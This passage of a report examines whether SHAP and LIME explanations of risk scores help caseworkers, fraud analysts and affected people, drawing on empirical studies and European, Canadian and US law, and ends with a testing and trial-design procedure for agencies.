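Confidence was only 0.03 points higher with a matching explanation than with none, but 0.25 points lower with an explanation that contained nothing the counsellors seemed to rely on. So most of the effect may be doubt about unfamiliar reasons rather than extra confidence in familiar ones, although the job centres themselves could account for some of the difference between the rows. The effect shrank quickly in less extreme comparisons, to 0.08 for four or more matches against at most one, and 0.03 for four or more against at most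 two. For inputs associated with changing the model's rating, the effects ranged from 0.10 to 0.27.

Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias and argue that it can lead to unfair decisions. If two people have the same high risk rating, a counsellor might give the last training place to the one whose rating has the more familiar explanation. This is plausible, but the experiment measured confidence, not whether the ratings were correct or who received help. A counsellor could sensibly be less confident in a rating with an unfamiliar explanation if that led them to check the record.

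The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. There are only 20 ways to choose three job centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled whole centres could not produce a p-value below 0.05. The researchers reshuffled individual observations instead, which treats people at the same centre as independent. They reply that the effect grew with the difference in matches, which a general difference between centres would not explain. Their measure of belief is imperfect too, because counsellors gave their final ratings after seeing the model's.

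### Correct decisions in fraud detection

Fraud analysts do a different job from caseworkers, but both review uncertain cases under time pressure, and researchers can often find out later whether an analyst was right. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three professional analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer. They were faster but much less accurate with a model's score than with the payment data alone, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

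That gain did not survive a more realistic test. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, worked with the same analysts and retailer but changed several things:

- About 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, as in normal work, instead of the 50 percent in the earlier test.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they usually can.
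- The main measure was lost revenue, which took account of the size of each payment. Letting a fraud through cost almost four times as much as blocking an honest payment of the same value.
- Some explanations listed randomly chosen inputs, to find out whether the content of an explanation mattered.

The model was a random forest, and analysts reviewed 500 payments under each condition.

| What analysts saw | Possible revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Decisions they felt sure of |
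|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 9.5% | 79 | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 24% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 27% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 36% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 | Similar to score alone |

Analysts worked faster with the score. Adding explanations slowed them down without reducing the losses. Explanations that listed random inputs led to decisions about as good as those made with real explanations, even though analysts felt less sure with the random ones and could apparently tell they were poor.

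The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Each condition contained roughly 75 frauds, and analysts caught about eight fewer with SHAP than with the score alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order. SHAP was the first type of explanation they saw and random explanations came near the end, so they may have learned to ignore explanations.

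Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise earlier research and argue that a useful trial needs the real task, real data, the people who normally do the job, and a group that sees the score without an explanation. A well-known study without such a group found that anaesthetists using a model with SHAP explanations predicted low blood oxygen better than anaesthetists working unaided. The improvement could have come entirely from the model's prediction.

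### Eight versions of SHAP

In 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of SHAP version affects users. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and payment fraud. The models were logistic regressions and tree ensembles. Participants saw a score, usually with a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values, and decided whether the case was a risk. They also reported their confidence and whether the explanation was clear.

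This table gives odds ratios for some of the versions. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the result was the same as with no explanation. For clarity, a ratio of 1 means the version was about as clear as the average explanation.

| Version of SHAP | Correct decision | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
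| Average values as reference | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Zeros as reference | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. With conditional SHAP, someone who would otherwise report strong confidence in 40 percent of cases would do so in about 51 percent, but would be right almost as often as before. The paper's abstract reports that explanations consistently increased confidence, but the increase was small and uncertain for marginal SHAP, the version an agency is most likely to use.

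The accuracy results don't rule out sizeable effects in either direction. For marginal SHAP, the reported error implies a 95 percent interval for the odds ratio from about 0.53 to 1.09. If participants were right 80 percent of the time without an explanation, they might be right 68 to 81 percent of the time with one.

The versions participants found clearest were not necessarily better in other ways. Participants found joint-marginal SHAP the clearest, although it can fill in background values that contradict one another. The all-zero reference confused them most but did best on a standard faithfulness test, which removes the highest-ranked inputs and measures how uncertain the model becomes.

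Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a risk of automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine. Participants in their study did become more confident without becoming more accurate, but measuring over-reliance directly would require comparing how often they followed a wrong score with and without an explanation. Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the model was wrong, which could mean that they copied its mistakes or that the same cases were hard for both.

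None of the datasets came from social services, and most participants were not professional reviewers. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company whose staff also took part in both earlier fraud studies, so the three studies are not independent.

### A child protection trial of the score

A score can improve decisions in child protection without making staff follow it automatically. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county. The teams that decide whether to investigate reported families could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal, but only for families chosen at random. They looked it up in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

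Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Hospital admissions are better evidence than agreement with the score or later removals, because they depend less on the agency's own decisions. The teams investigated more of the children who later showed signs of harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more children with high scores, so they were not simply following the scores.

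One possible reason, based on the teams' notes, is that they seem to have paid more attention to family structure and to how the current allegation fitted the family's history when they had the score. The benefits were greatest in complex cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the effort of searching old records, so they could focus more on information the model did not have.

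The trial compared a score with no score, so it can't show whether adding SHAP values would have helped. It does show that a decision aid can be useful without a detailed explanation. Grimon and Mills think it helped that staff understood what information the model used, which many of Allegheny's screeners did not. General training may provide some of that benefit without another display. Wan and colleagues likewise recommend teaching staff how a model works and where it fails, instead of presenting its explanations as causes.

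The tool's developers lead the research programme that the trial belongs to, but Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance. They also report that teams given the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a detectable increase in harm. Only about 4 percent of the children in the sample were Black, so a real increase would have been hard to detect.

### Can an explanation help staff catch an error?

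Staff often have information that a model lacks, and attributions could show them where it is relevant. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a family whose score seemed high mainly because the report included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. If a display had listed the father's record as the largest contribution to the score, a screener who knew this but didn't already doubt the score might have noticed the problem too.

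The best argument for showing explanations to caseworkers is that they can combine them with what they know about the family. A father's record could top the list of factors for many correct scores too, so it warns of a possible error only when the screener knows that he is absent. A fraud analyst with little information beyond the payment record has less to add, so the negative results from fraud detection may not apply to child welfare.

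There is evidence that staff can catch a model's errors, but much less evidence that explanations help them do so. According to Kawakami and colleagues, an earlier analysis of Allegheny's decisions by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers could reliably detect and override erroneous scores. Those workers saw no attributions. In the Sibyl study, a few screeners said that the display gave the wrong weight to certain inputs or that the model had missed an important fact. But Zytek and colleagues did not see screeners use explanations to correct the model's reasoning. Screeners who thought a score was wrong tended to disregard it altogether, possibly because they had too little time to do anything else.

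A list of attributions would not reveal some errors. In another Allegheny case, the score was low, but the caller raised concerns about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, so the list could not include it. A screener might notice that the relative was missing from the list, but only after recognising the danger from the call.

Even when the list reveals an irrelevant record, the screener cannot tell from it what the score should have been. Changing an input may not lower a neural network's score by that input's SHAP value, so a screener who mentally subtracted the absent father's SHAP value could reject a score that would still have been high without him. Running the network again without him would show the new score, but the county would need to log such changes because it worries about staff manipulating scores.

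Attributions might also help staff defend a decision. Allegheny's staff had to write a reason when they overrode a mandatory investigation, and some wanted help justifying decisions to the caseworkers who would have to visit the family. A list of attributions that named the absent father would give a supervisor a specific reason to write down. But the supervisor could use a plausible list to defend an investigation based on a wrong score, so an agency can't treat better justifications as evidence of better decisions.

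## What explanation is owed to the person the score is about?

The person being scored usually sees less than the staff do and has more reason to question the result. In Sweden, the Public Employment Service has sent jobseekers letters based partly on a post-hoc explanation of a neural network. The agency's decision aid, launched in 2020, helps decide who can join Prepare and Match, a programme that offers training or guidance from a provider the jobseeker chooses. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) compares the wording of these letters with how the system worked.

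### Four factors in a letter

The network was trained on 1.1 million snapshots of jobseekers taken over ten years. It estimates a person's probability of finding a job within six months from details such as age, education and past unemployment, along with data about their postal area. A separate rule combines this probability with how long the person has been unemployed and classes them as too near to the job market, suitable for the programme, or too far from it. Only people in the middle group are offered a place. The agency sets the boundaries between the groups and sometimes moves them, partly to keep enrolment within budget.

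Software writes the letter, which names four factors, including how long the person has been unemployed and their city of residence. The length of unemployment always comes first, and LIME ranks the other three. People who are refused get a written statement only if they ask for one.

The letters name the factors without giving their values, so a jobseeker can't check whether the agency has the right dates. They also leave out the boundaries, so someone refused because the agency had moved a boundary would not know that was the reason. Because LIME explains only the job probability, a letter can also misstate which way a factor affected the decision. Berman imagines a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a 40 percent chance of finding a job. The system classes this person as too near to the job market because the unemployment is recent. If age had lowered the estimated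 chance, the letter could still list age as a factor in that assessment, as though being 50 had brought the person closer to a job.

SHAP values would show whether each factor raised or lowered the predicted chance of employment, but they would not solve this problem. A factor that raises that chance helps someone the agency considers too far from the job market and hurts someone it considers too near.

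Berman concludes that the letters make it hard for jobseekers to understand or contest a decision. Berman analysed texts and did not ask jobseekers what they understood. The study also covers only the first version of the programme, which the agency replaced in April 2023.

One of Berman's proposed letters omits the list of factors and would instead tell the jobseeker, for example, that their need for support is 4 out of 10 and that the programme accepts people between 3 and 7. Berman also suggests replacing the network. In the agency's own tests, the network was 68 percent accurate, a linear model was 66 percent accurate, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models was 74 percent accurate.

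### What European law requires

The leading European judgment on explaining automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

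The person must be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company must explain its model even if the model is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far the result would have changed with different data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

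The Court did not discuss SHAP or any other attribution method. A list of SHAP values would help show which data the system used. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had asked for something similar, the value assigned to CK for each factor. But the list alone would probably not be enough, because it leaves out the rule that turns a score into a decision and doesn't show what different data would have produced. A list that misrepresented how the model produced the score would also fail to describe the procedure "actually applied".

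This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which seems to exclude decision aids. But in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Swedish jobseekers might be able to use that argument, because the agency told caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases, and caseworkers who wanted to overrule a refusal had to go to a special working group that rarely allowed exceptions. Neither judgment settles how the test applies to a public agency whose staff sign the decision.

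Article 86 of the EU AI Act avoids that difficulty because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if a person makes them. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as employment and access to essential services. A tool used to decide who gets a benefit is likely to qualify. Child welfare screening is harder to classify because an investigation is not a benefit.

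The start date of this right is less clear. Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. The agency could reply that no system is high-risk until the classification rules take effect, and courts have not settled the point. Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas describes a grace period in the final text (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and Kennedys wrote that the earlier proposal would give public authorities until 2 August 2030 (*The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*).

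SHAP values might help explain the "main elements of the decision", but they can't explain the system's role. A jobseeker would also need to know, for example, whether the caseworker was free to disagree with the system.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, so it does not bind a city such as London, Ontario. It covers systems that assist or replace officials, and requires a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. When a department denies someone a benefit, the explanation should include the main factors behind the decision and the ways to challenge it. SHAP values could suggest some of the main factors in the score, but the official may have had other reasons for the decision.

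In the United States, the constitutional right to due process protects people from losing certain benefits without fair procedures. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required agencies to tell welfare recipients why they planned to stop their payments and to let them respond first. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho ruled against the state's formula for setting Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities because it was too unreliable and the state gave people too little help to challenge its results. A faithful list of SHAP attributions would not have made the formula reliable. Due process protections are weaker for someone who is only hoping for discretionary help, such as a higher place on a housing list.

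### What it takes to contest a decision

To contest a decision, a person needs to know what data the agency used, what rule it applied and where the threshold was. They also need someone with the power to correct the record and reconsider the case. Berman compares the jobseekers' letters with one from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about a reduced disability payment. The agency told the recipient that they had worked 24 hours a week for more than three months, and that they could get a half payment only if their capacity for work was reduced by at least half. The recipient could dispute the hours, or argue that working those hours did not prove their health had improved.

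The two-input network from earlier sections shows what SHAP adds and leaves out. Suppose a city offers help to anyone scoring above 0.50. A client has spent many nights in a shelter and has no subsidy, but the database wrongly records one, so the client scores 0.30. With the four kinds of client as the background, the SHAP values are +0.15 for shelter nights and −0.20 for the subsidy.

The client can spot the mistake if the letter reads "has a subsidy: −0.20", but probably not if it reads only "subsidy status", as the Swedish letters would. Even the fuller version doesn't show how much the mistake changed the score. Removing the −0.20 suggests a score of 0.50, still too low for help, but running the network again with the correct record gives 0.80.

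A more useful letter would give the recorded values, the score, the threshold and how changing any record the client disputes would affect the result. It would also name someone who can correct the records. None of this requires SHAP, although attributions could help the client decide which records to check first.

The threshold matters even if every record is correct. If the city ran short of places and raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.85, a client scoring 0.80 would lose their offer of help while their SHAP values stayed the same. They would be refused because of a budget decision, which they might want to challenge politically instead of disputing their own file.

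### Can people recognise an unfair decision?

In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice discrimination. In an online panel, 800 people imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. They were given the details of a real woman in the data whom the algorithm would have accepted if she had been a man, but the instructions did not mention this. Half of the participants saw "Gender: Female" in the list of information that the algorithm used. For the other half, the algorithm did not use sex.

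Each group was divided among four conditions, with 100 people in each. People in the first condition got no explanation, and those in the second saw a scorecard that gave points for each answer. Those in the third saw a bar chart of Shapley values from a small neural network, and those in the fourth learned how a different loan amount or a shorter repayment period would have led to acceptance. This table shows how many people made a critical comment.

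| Explanation | Sexist decision | Sex not used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Not reported |
| Scorecard | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley chart | 55% | 44% |
| Changes that would lead to acceptance | 38% | 39% |

People who saw the Shapley chart also rated the sexist decision as somewhat less fair and less trustworthy than the other one. John-Mathews concludes that only the Shapley explanations had significant power to expose the discrimination. The comments don't support such a clear ranking, because the scorecard produced a larger difference in them than the chart did. The chart also drew no more criticism of the sexist decision than giving no explanation did. Everyone in that condition had already read that sex was an input, so the chart may have added little.

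In the scorecard printed for the sexist decision, the applicant's points add up to 243, above the 210 needed for a loan, but the text gives a total of 201, which belongs to the version that omits sex as a factor. If participants saw this error, it could have affected their comments.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a social service. The explanation mentioned only the loan amount and repayment period because an applicant can change those, so it hid the role of sex. The Court of Justice has suggested this general kind of explanation, but an agency that uses it should not limit it to things the person can change. An applicant can't act on "You would have been accepted if you were a man", but would need to know it to challenge the decision.

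The results also differed by education. Among people with higher education who saw the scorecard or the Shapley chart, 62 percent criticised the sexist decision and 46 percent criticised the other one. Among those without higher education, the figures were 40 and 31 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. An agency that relies on people to report unfair scores may therefore hear less from those with less education. However, the participants were imagining a refusal, and people who had really lost a service might read an explanation more carefully.

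### Letters written by language models

An agency could ask a large language model to turn SHAP values into a personal letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites earlier research in which lay readers preferred such narratives to the SHAP values and found them easier to understand. The paper tests whether the narratives are accurate and whether they treat social groups differently.

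The study used four datasets covering credit, employment, school results and law school admission, with 100 unfavourable decisions from each. Random forests made the predictions, but the writing step would be much the same for a neural network. Five language models received each person's details and the three largest SHAP values, then wrote an explanation of up to 250 words.

The narratives usually gave the right values but sometimes reversed the direction of an input's influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for GPT-4o mini. If errors were independent, about 36 percent of GPT-4o mini's letters would have all three directions right. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same letters.

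Most of these errors turned a point in the person's favour into a reason for the refusal. Some students who had never failed a class, for example, read that their record showed past challenges. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. They are particularly harmful in a letter, because the person might use an appeal to argue about a factor that had helped them.

The errors affected women more often than men. In the employment data, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in the forest, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important input right for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men.

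Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more accurate, but when it knew law school applicants' race, it told 38 percent of non-white applicants that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision, compared with 12 percent of white applicants. These disclaimers took up space, and letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 percent of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 28 percent when the model did not know their race or gender.

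Leaving out race, sex and similar details removed most of the differences in tone and coverage, but not the reversed effects. Only the two most expensive models showed no significant difference between groups without those details, and a test of 100 cases per dataset could easily miss a small difference. Social services may have trouble using these models because their records are often too sensitive to send to an outside company. An agency could run a smaller model on its own computers, but the smaller models in this study were the least accurate.

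The study did not test how people read the letters. It checked them only against the SHAP values, so a letter that passed could still repeat a misleading attribution in more convincing prose. A fixed template that inserts the recorded values and the threshold would avoid most of the reversed effects, as long as someone checks the template against the whole decision, including any rule applied after the network.

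## What should be tested before anyone relies on an explanation?

An explanation can fail because the model predicts badly, because the software describes the model wrongly, or because staff read a correct description and decide no better than before. An agency needs several tests, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least work, because an early failure can make the later ones pointless. This table shows which claim the agency should give up if a given test fails.

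| Test | Claim to give up after a failure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on later cases and in each group | The score is good enough to act on |
| Networks with known behaviour | The software finds the inputs a network relies on |
| Repeated calculations | The order of the listed inputs means something |
| Retrained networks | The list would survive the next retraining |
| Realistic cases | The list describes how the network treats real people |
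| Questions to readers | Staff or clients understand the list |
| Randomised trial | The explanation improves decisions |
| Monitoring | The earlier results still hold |

A failure doesn't have to end every use. A developer could go on debugging with a list that caseworkers can't understand.

### Write down the claim first

The agency should begin by writing down who will read the explanation, which decision it should help with, and what it should achieve. The intended benefit should be a claim that a test could refute, such as that housing workers who see the explanation will overrule more wrong scores without overruling more right ones. "More transparency" is a poor claim because no result could refute it.

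Next comes the technical record. The ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in 2026 covers it well:

- the model, its training data and the output being explained, such as a probability or log-odds
- what counts as one input, and how the display groups, rounds or hides values
- the background data
- how the method fills in unknown inputs
- how it samples sets of inputs
- which mathematical guarantees hold
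- the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining error
- the result of a check with random weights or shuffled outcomes
- one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- known weaknesses that apply to this case

Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an accepted standard. Their example for a credit model fits in a short paragraph. In it, they specify 14 inputs and 1,000 background records, and warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A complete record lets somebody else repeat the calculation, but the explanation could still be useless. The checklist has no item for the reader or the decision, so a social service has to add those itself.

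### Test the model before its explanation

The forecast itself needs testing, because an explanation can accurately describe how a network produced a bad forecast. The developer should train the network on cases before a certain date and test it on cases after that date. A six-month forecast like London's needs a six-month gap between the two. On 1 January, nobody knows whether a client assessed in October will be chronically homeless in April, so a network meant to start work that day can learn only from records up to the previous 1 July. If the developer includes later records, the network gets information from the future and the test result will be too good. The agency can then run the network for a few months, storing the scores without showing them to staff, and compare them with what happens.

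Some agencies have published results of this kind for other models. Los Angeles County uses a model to identify people at risk of homelessness who have not asked for help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025), 24 percent of the people it rated as high risk became homeless, compared with 7 percent of the whole sample of about 47,000. The model was much better than chance, but about three out of four people it flagged did not become homeless. These figures come from the data that the developers used to build the model, and the model could do worse in later years.

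Comparing a model with whatever the agency uses now is more informative than comparing it with chance. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that researchers in California compared a model similar to Allegheny's with the risk questionnaire that child welfare staff already filled in. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model rated highest, 74.9 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the questionnaire rated highest. Foster care placement is itself an agency's decision, but the model was clearly better at predicting it.

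The developer should repeat the test for each group of clients. California Policy Lab's *New Report* says that the model had similar false negative rates for most groups in Los Angeles, meaning that it missed a similar share of the people who became homeless in each. False alarm rates could still differ. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If only 40 people in a group became homeless and the model found 32 of them, its true recall for that group could plausibly be between 68 and 92 percent.

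### Try the software on networks with known behaviour

The quickest way to check the explanation software is to run it on a network so small that we already know the answer. In our two-input network, with the four kinds of client as the background, marginal SHAP should return 0.25 and 0.20 for a client with many shelter nights and no subsidy. If it doesn't, the software may be explaining log-odds instead of the probability, or may have paired the values with the wrong columns.

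We can't work out the right answer for a large network by hand, but a developer can plant an input that the network is bound to use:

1. Add an invented yes/no field to a copy of the training records, such as the colour of the client's paper folder.
2. Make the field match the outcome for 90 percent of clients.
3. Train the same type of network on these records.
4. Switch the field in some test cases and check that the scores change. If they do not, the network has ignored the field and the test cannot start.
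5. Explain the cases in which the switch made a large difference, and count how often the folder colour appears among the top three inputs.
6. Train another network with folder colours assigned at random, and check that the field rarely appears.

If the folder colour appears in 190 of 200 explanations, the software's true success rate is probably between 91 and 97 percent. Sarpong and Commey describe a version of the test that Bastings and colleagues designed for text classifiers, with planted words instead of a planted field. The test has an advantage over asking staff whether an explanation looks right, because the developer knows what the network relies on.

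The planted field has to resemble the error the developer is worried about. Software that finds a strong, simple signal may miss one that matters only for clients with many shelter nights. It's therefore worth planting several fields, including one that affects 2 percent of clients and one that nearly duplicates an existing record. A pass shows that the method can find such signals in networks of this type, but not that its list for the agency's own network is complete.

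Adebayo and colleagues proposed two further checks, which Sarpong and Commey include in their checklist. In the first, the developer replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and explains the same clients again. The attributions should change a great deal, because the network has lost everything it learned. One way to compare two lists of attributions, *a* and *b*, is their cosine similarity:

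similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The cosine similarity between two lists of explanation scores is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and near 0 if they are unrelated. If a client's scores are 0.25 and 0.20 for the trained network, and 0.02 and −0.03 for a network with random weights, the similarity is −0.09. In Sarpong and Commey's credit example, anything below 0.1 appears to count as a pass. Two short lists can match or differ by chance, so the developer should use many clients and several sets of random weights.

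This check is most useful for methods that pass credit backwards through the layers by special rules. Guided backpropagation, one such method, failed it. KernelSHAP will pass almost automatically, because it works only from the network's outputs and its values must add up to the difference between two of those outputs. A failure would most likely come from a software bug, such as a program still explaining a stored copy of the old network.

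In the second check, the developer shuffles the outcomes among the training clients and trains a new network. Shuffling breaks any real link between the inputs and the outcomes, so the explanations should again look different. The agency can also use the result to estimate noise. If networks trained on shuffled outcomes often give some input a SHAP value of 0.08, a value of 0.08 from the real network isn't good evidence of a real pattern.

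Sarpong and Commey call both checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can respond to the weights and still rank the inputs wrongly. They regard a third test, remove and retrain, as one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness. The developer removes the inputs that the explanations rank highest, trains a new network without them, and repeats this with inputs chosen at random. Accuracy should fall further when the highest-ranked inputs are removed. But the inputs in welfare records overlap so much that the new network may find the same information in those that remain, and then a faithful explanation would appear to fail.

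An explanation with a good faithfulness score may also fail to satisfy the law. Günther and colleagues, whose proofs about uninformative explanations are discussed above, doubt that local explanations in their current form could meet Article 86 of the EU AI Act, though their opinion has no legal force.

### Repeat whatever involved chance

To measure how much explanations vary by chance, the developer can take 200 clients and explain the network's output for each one ten times with new random seeds, ten times with new background cases, and once with each of ten retrained networks. The developer should report how often the top input changes and how many of the top three stay the same.

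These results should be reported separately because they call for different remedies. Suppose the top input changes in 2 percent of runs with new seeds, 5 percent with new background data, and 30 percent with retrained networks. Drawing more samples would hardly help, because most of the instability comes from retraining. The agency could average several networks, or tell staff that the order of the list may change the next time the network is retrained. The developer should also check whether the scores themselves changed, since a client's score moving from 0.80 to 0.40 is a more serious problem than an unstable explanation.

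At the speed of London's LIME explanations, 2,000 runs would take less than five hours. KernelSHAP would take about 23 hours at the 42 seconds per client estimated earlier. Retraining the network ten times takes more computing time, but no staff time beyond the developer's.

Explanations should also be stable across similar clients. To measure this, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues change a record slightly and divide the change in the attributions by the change in the score. If one more shelter night changes the score by 0.01 and the attributions by 0.10, the ratio is 10, and two almost identical clients could receive noticeably different reasons. An explanation that never changes would have the lowest ratio, so a very low ratio isn't necessarily good.

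When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both explain the same output for the same inputs. The developer then compares how the methods treat unknown inputs and which reference they use, and reruns each with far more samples. If the methods still differ once all of these match, the disagreement is real. Passing these tests shows that the explanation is repeatable, but a method that makes the same mistake every time would also pass.

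### Use records that could belong to someone

Before this test, the developer groups inputs that determine each other, such as ages and age bands. The software can then save 1,000 of the altered records it creates, and an experienced caseworker can mark the ones that could not describe a real person.

A caseworker may not spot every unlikely combination, so the developer can also train a simple model to tell altered records from real ones. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the simple model can't distinguish them, and the explanation is based on records like those the network was trained on. If the AUC is close to 1, the developer should also compute conditional SHAP and check whether the ranking of the inputs changes.

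The test cases should include real but unusual records, such as those of a client on their first day in a shelter, a parent with no recorded date of birth, and someone who has just moved from another city. For each record, the developer can make a correction that might occur in practice, such as adding the missing date, and run the network again to see how the score actually changes. If the explanation suggested a very different effect, staff should not use it to guess what a correction would do.

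Testing explanations on realistic cases matters most when an agency buys a network from a supplier. A network can behave differently on altered records than on real ones, and realistic cases make that difference harder to hide. But these cases come from the past, and a new policy can produce combinations of inputs that nobody has tested.

### Ask readers questions that have answers

People can like an explanation and still misread it. A better test asks staff questions to which the developer knows the answer:

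- Did the subsidy record raise or lower this score, and compared with whom?
- If the record is wrong and we correct it, will the score fall below the threshold?
- Would giving this client a subsidy reduce their risk?

The right answer to the last two questions is often "I can't tell from this list", so that has to be one of the options. The agency should also give some readers the score without the explanation to see how many questions they can answer from general knowledge.

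Staff can also try to predict the network's score for an altered record, with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve their predictions, they probably haven't learned from it how the network behaves. Some of the lists they see should come from the network trained on shuffled outcomes. If staff find those lists just as convincing, the agency should disregard their opinion that the real ones look sensible.

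Clients need a separate test because they have different knowledge and want different things from the explanation. They should read the actual letter and say which record they would dispute, and why. A pass shows that people understand what they read, but it doesn't show whether they will make better decisions.

### Run a trial with three groups

People's opinions of a tool are a poor guide to how well they perform with it. *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent more productive, when they had taken 19 percent longer. Technical measures aren't a reliable substitute either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested measures such as faithfulness and concluded that they poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they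 felt.

A trial should randomly assign reviews to three conditions, in which reviewers see the case file alone, the file with a score, or the file with a score and an explanation. The first condition is the baseline for judging whether the score helps at all. The difference between the other two is the effect of the explanation. An agency could also follow Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who used the same screen layout in every condition that showed an explanation and a statistical model that allowed for differences between cases and between reviewers.

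The share of correct decisions is not enough by itself to judge an explanation. Suppose the score is right in 80 percent of cases, and two different explanations each raise the share of correct decisions from 70 to 75 percent.

| | Right scores followed | Wrong scores overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| First explanation | 90% | 15% | 75% |
| Second explanation | 80% | 55% | 75% |

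Staff catch half as many wrong scores with the first explanation as they did before, so it has increased over-reliance. They would be right even more often, 80 percent of the time, if they followed every score. The trial must therefore include cases in which the model is wrong, and the agency must report the results on those cases separately.

Wrong scores should appear in the test about as often as they do at work, since staff who see one in every second case will quickly learn to distrust the tool. The test should use past cases, because a deliberately wrong score on a live case could harm a family. The wrong scores that Allegheny's screeners overrode were accidental and came from a fault in the tool's first year.

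### How many reviews a trial needs

If *p*₁ is the share of correct decisions with the score alone and *p*₂ the share with an explanation, the number of reviews needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning that it will detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 70 to 75 percent,

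*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

Three groups of 1,250 reviews would require 3,750 in total. With 500 in each group, as in the fraud trial described earlier, a trial starting from 70 percent could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 78 percent. With 1,250, about 250 reviews in each group would involve wrong scores. That is enough to detect a change of about 12 percentage points in how often staff overrule those scores, and therefore to distinguish the two explanations in the table.

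The formula assumes that the reviews are independent. In practice the same worker reviews many cases, and a cautious worker is cautious in all of them. If each worker reviews *m* cases in a single condition, the agency should multiply *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

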